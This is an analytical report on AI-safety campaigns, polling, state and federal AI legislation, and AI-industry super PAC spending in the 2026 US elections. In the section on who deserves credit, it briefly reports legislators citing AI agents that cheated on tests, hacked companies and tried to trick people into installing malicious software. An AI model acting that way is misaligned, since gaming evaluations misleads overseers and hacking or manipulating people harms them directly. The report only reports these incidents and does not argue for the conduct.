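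Campaigners could instead lead with deliberate misuse. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. An engineered pandemic is a catastrophic risk that people would cause, so campaigners can explain it without a theory about what a superintelligence would want. It also gives them a direct argument for safeguards such as testing whether models help users make weapons. The poll measured only which danger worried people more, so it does not show whether this message would bring anyone to a meeting.

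### Does mentioning the benefits help?

No good published experiment seems to have tested these campaigns' central message, that AI could bring great benefits but needs safeguards because it could also cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi gave some people headlines about benefits and others headlines about dangers, but did not give both to the same person. The AI Policy Institute's data-centre questions come closer. They show that safeguards make people more willing to accept AI development, but not whether promising benefits makes people more willing to demand safeguards.

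Talking about cures could help the case for safeguards by making a campaigner sound fair-minded and giving people something to protect. It could also weaken the case by reassuring people that AI is going well and needs no new rules.

A campaign that reassures people enough to make them enthusiastic about AI might lose some of their support for rules. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 43% of people with a very positive view of AI said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those whose views were equally positive and negative and 83% of those with a very negative view. This is only a correlation, and just 84 people were very positive. Something else, such as a general distrust of companies, could make people both dislike AI and want it regulated. Enthusiasm would be unlikely to turn many people against rules altogether, since only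 4% of the most positive group thought the government had done too much.

A proper test would randomly assign people to read about the benefits, the dangers, both or neither, then ask whether they supported a specific safeguard with a stated drawback. If support were around 80%, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. They should also ask how much the issue would affect people's votes, and repeat the questions some weeks later. Because 86% already favour independent standards, a better message can add few supporters, but it could make existing ones care more.

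## What have the campaigns won in legislatures and elections?

Public support for safeguards has led to laws mainly in the states. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. Congress passed none, though it twice declined to override the states' laws. Campaigners took part in almost all of these decisions, but so did governors, AI companies and investors, and it is often hard to tell whose efforts decided the outcome.

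### The veto of SB 1047

Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the sponsors of SB 1047, which in California means they helped shape and promote the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent venture capitalists opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

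To pass the bill, Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier AI, criminal penalties for lying to that agency, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then offered the amended bill tentative support, and both houses passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his veto message, he also made a nearly opposite complaint, that a law covering only the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

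Campaigners can fairly take credit for getting the bill written and passed by the legislature, but their opponents then needed to persuade only Governor Newsom to veto it. Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report.

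### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tied their version to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise but abandoned it a day later, after child-safety groups and conservatives such as Steve Bannon attacked it. On 1 July she and Maria Cantwell moved to delete the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

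Fewer senators opposed preemption than the 99 who voted to delete the moratorium. After Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium's supporters no longer had the votes to keep it, and even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to delete it. Many of the 99 would have supported another way of overriding state laws.

Outside pressure mattered, because Blackburn had accepted a deal and then changed her mind under criticism. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and they had more influence than AI safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode also lobbied against it. Blackburn's main concern was for children and for Tennessee's musicians, whose voices a state law protects from AI imitation. The vote shows that a broad coalition can influence the Senate, but it is weak evidence that arguments about extinction persuade senators.

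### What the governors signed

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Encode and Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature's final vote. In the summer, the bill required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law also lacked SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its shutdown requirement.

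New York's RAISE Act lost more between passage and signature. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on dangerous releases, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Field reports in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it without changes, calling it "minimalist guardrails". Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. New York did gain an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

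In Illinois, campaigners won a demand they had lost earlier. SB 315, which became law in 2026, was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to a California State Senate press release. Legislators kept that requirement despite criticism from Build American AI. This is the best example of a core demand surviving an industry objection, although companies were not united against it, since Anthropic also wanted outside evaluation.

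### Britain's missing bill

British campaigners got less from their government, although it was more sympathetic. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it did not publish a bill that year or the next. British newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to act before the Trump administration, which disliked new rules.

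The dozens of members of Parliament ControlAI had won over could do little about this, because the British government largely controls which bills get time for debate. Backbenchers who sign a statement may still be unable to bring a law to a vote, which helps explain why one of ControlAI's allies was trying to amend a cybersecurity bill in March 2026.

### The fight over federal law

In November 2025, House Republicans again considered a moratorium, this time as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and a draft executive order proposed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. State attorneys general objected again, as did more than 270 state lawmakers, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). In a letter opposing both the moratorium and the order, Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman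 from California, defended SB 53 as a law that protects people "without slowing innovation". Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill.

Trump still signed the executive order on 11 December. It created the task force and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. But an order can discourage legislators who have not yet acted. Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Fiefia defied the White House, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, and won in June.

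Some of President Trump's own supporters wanted more regulation. In May 2026 more than 60 of them, including Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to require a government review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). By then, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. Trump's order a few weeks later kept reviews voluntary. The companies had already accepted voluntary reviews, so the letter may have added little.

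ARI had more visible results in the House. Roll Call reported that in June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. That week she published a draft of the Great American AI Act that still included a three-year preemption of state laws. A month later, the FRONTIER Act overrode a narrower set of state laws. ARI's pressure may have contributed to the change, but Trahan and her Republican co-author had presented the June text as a draft for comment, and industry and labour groups had also complained about it.

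### Where the election money came from

The industry had meanwhile turned to elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC network behind Build American AI, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million to support candidates who want light federal rules to replace state ones. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

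The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its central group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that said in June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. When announcing the first gift, Anthropic (2026) made almost the same case as the campaigners, that AI will bring "enormous benefits" but such a powerful technology also carries considerable risks.

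Whether Anthropic paid for election advertising is disputed. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported in February that the money would support candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Public First Action transferred nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money could have come from other donors, since Public First Action raised far more than Anthropic gave. But a large gift for education frees a group to spend its other money on candidates. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave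 more than $2 million.

A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, began in June with money from tech workers, unions and parents. It had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026).

The campaigners' side raised less than the industry but at first spent more. Rogelberg reports that by late June, super PACs that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while those that favoured lighter rules had spent about $22 million. By election day, AI super PACs had together spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to figures Stan cites from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Leading the Future's share was therefore probably no more than about $50 million, well below the $140 million it had announced.

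Part of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Two of its affiliates paid a total of $38.7 million to newly created Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other services, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this illegally hides who really did the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal, and the Federal Election Commission lacks enough members to rule on the complaint.

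### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The primary for an open, safely Democratic seat in Manhattan drew more of this money than any other race. Leading the Future's main target was candidate Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. By mid-February the group had spent $1.1 million on messages against him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

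By the 23 June vote, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million. Stan puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind.

Both men supported AI safeguards, though, so the industry did not gain an ally on regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. On election night he told both sets of AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

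Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that "the backlash from their push" had brought Bores close to victory, and pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. His explanation is plausible, since the attacks made Bores nationally known. But Calvin is an ally, and nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from that of the at least $15 million of advertising that supported Bores.

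The result also does not show that the attacks defeated Bores. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him with $10 million. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one and still lost, which if anything suggests that such spending can achieve little.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that both networks were also sending a signal to other politicians. In his account, Leading the Future's signal was that legislators who wrote an AI law without the industry's approval would face millions of dollars in attacks, and Public First's was that they would receive even more in support. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

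### The November results

Both networks became cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election as of 26 October. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

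One reason to distrust super PACs' claimed win rates is that they include safe seats. Fairshake, the crypto-industry super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, reported backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts its record at 74 out of 74 in races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 out of 18 in competitive races. A super PAC can improve its record, and gain some gratitude, by giving modest sums to candidates who would have won anyway.

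Most of the race results below come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham (White counts nearly $4.1 million) | Graham lost |
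| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for the Republican Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
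| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. The winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and proposed a two-year moratorium on new data centres in the state. Friedman (2026) points out in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that Leading the Future did back two winners in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz kept his seat in Congress and Byron Donalds won the governorship.

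A candidate's party explains these results better than the candidate's position on AI. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and Republicans lost five of the six November races in the table. Public First's candidate in Alabama and Leading the Future's candidate in South Carolina both lost. Wealthy donors from other industries did badly too. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost and that two billionaires lost their own races.

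AI still played a part, mostly through data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and 56% of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI or data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. These results are a mandate for lower electricity bills and local control more than for audits of frontier models, though the candidates who benefited will also have votes on those audits.

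The networks tend to leave AI out of their advertisements, which makes the results even harder to interpret. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement that presented Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his primary, but his win does not show that his voters favored light regulation.

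Public First's support for regulation also had limits. In the Illinois primaries in March, its Democratic arm and a rival industry super PAC both opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy rules on AI, The Republic reported.

### The Guardrails Action letter

Progressive campaigners also tried to make AI money a liability. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations urged Democrats endorsed by Leading the Future to disavow it (Tech Oversight Project, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobbying group, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People* (2026).

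On 7 October a group called Guardrails Action went further and warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported: the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California. These were its first general-election advertisements (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). All three races were still too close to call the morning after the election.

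The threat came four weeks before the vote, when most candidates had already settled their positions, and $1.2 million is small compared with Leading the Future's budget. No public evidence suggests that the threat led any candidate to make a promise. It may matter more for 2028, if legislators come to believe that they will lose volunteers and votes by opposing safeguards.

Campaigners have a better case that they influenced the donors. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future that autumn after pressure from tech workers. Few campaigns can point to an opponent taking back so large a sum. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though he said this after a run of bad headlines about his own company.

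### Who deserves the credit?

Even where a law passed, campaigners were rarely the only people asking for it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and lobbied for other state laws. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future exists because of that lobbying, and doubts that any of the contest would have happened without it. Employees of AI companies and prominent scientists were also warning the public at the same time.

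In 2026 the most persuasive arguments for safeguards came from AI incidents rather than from lobbyists. In September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. It called these incidents "a warning shot to us all". Amodei cited the Hugging Face breach when he called for a slowdown.

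Campaigners can reply that an incident alone does not produce a bill. When the breach happened, legislators could take up texts on audits and incident reports that campaigners had spent three years preparing. This may be the campaigners' largest contribution, but it is among the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how Congress would have reacted without those drafts. Deterrence is just as hard to observe, because no vote is recorded when a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of attack advertisements.

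A partial test is to compare what campaigners first asked for with what became law.

| Demand | Who made it | What became law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on the most powerful models | The 2023 pause letter | Nothing |
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as introduced | Both, in California and New York |
| Independent audits | The pause letter; SB 1047; early versions of SB 53 | Required in Illinois, removed in California |
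| A dedicated regulator | The pause letter; early versions of SB 1047 | A small office in New York |
| A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | SB 1047; the RAISE Act as passed | Nothing in California or New York |
| Protection for whistleblowers | SB 1047 | California, for a narrower group of employees |
| New liability for catastrophic harm | The pause letter; SB 1047 | Nothing in California or New York, though people can still sue for negligence |

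Legislators mostly kept the disclosure duties and removed the power to forbid. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the surviving provisions were the ones that required the least change from them. The laws did improve on those voluntary promises by making them enforceable and preventing companies from quietly dropping them. But if campaigners had been the decisive force, more of the clauses that companies disliked would probably have survived, as the audit requirement did in Illinois.

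The test has limits, because many groups may have shaped a demand that became law, and a failed demand may still have made a milder version look reasonable. It works better for defensive campaigns, such as the one against preemption. Supporters of preemption had the president, most Republican leaders and much of the industry on their side, yet they failed twice in Congress in 2025. They would probably have succeeded without organised opposition from states, child-safety groups and AI campaigners.

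### What the next Congress has before it

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act, the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill and the Sanders and Casar ban are all pending, and Cantwell's framework is not yet a bill. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both houses. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could give her release-approval plan a hearing. Newsweek reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are forming the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first to focus on the risks of advanced AI. One of its founders, George Whitesides,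 rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and describes safe and controllable AI as "the only path to unlocking its full promise".

Sympathetic majorities may not be enough to pass laws. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, which would give them about 54, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures and could veto a bill, and Democrats were on course for 258 House seats, short of the 290 votes needed to override him. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, doubts that Congress will regulate an industry that funds its members. Replying to Amodei, who plans to lobby for strong rules, he said that technology executives write the rules for themselves.

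Supporters of a federal law will therefore need Republican votes, and many Republicans will want preemption in return. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as the new Congress meets, so companies will have a new reason to press for that bargain. Campaigners will have to decide how strong a federal law must be to justify giving up the state laws they have won.
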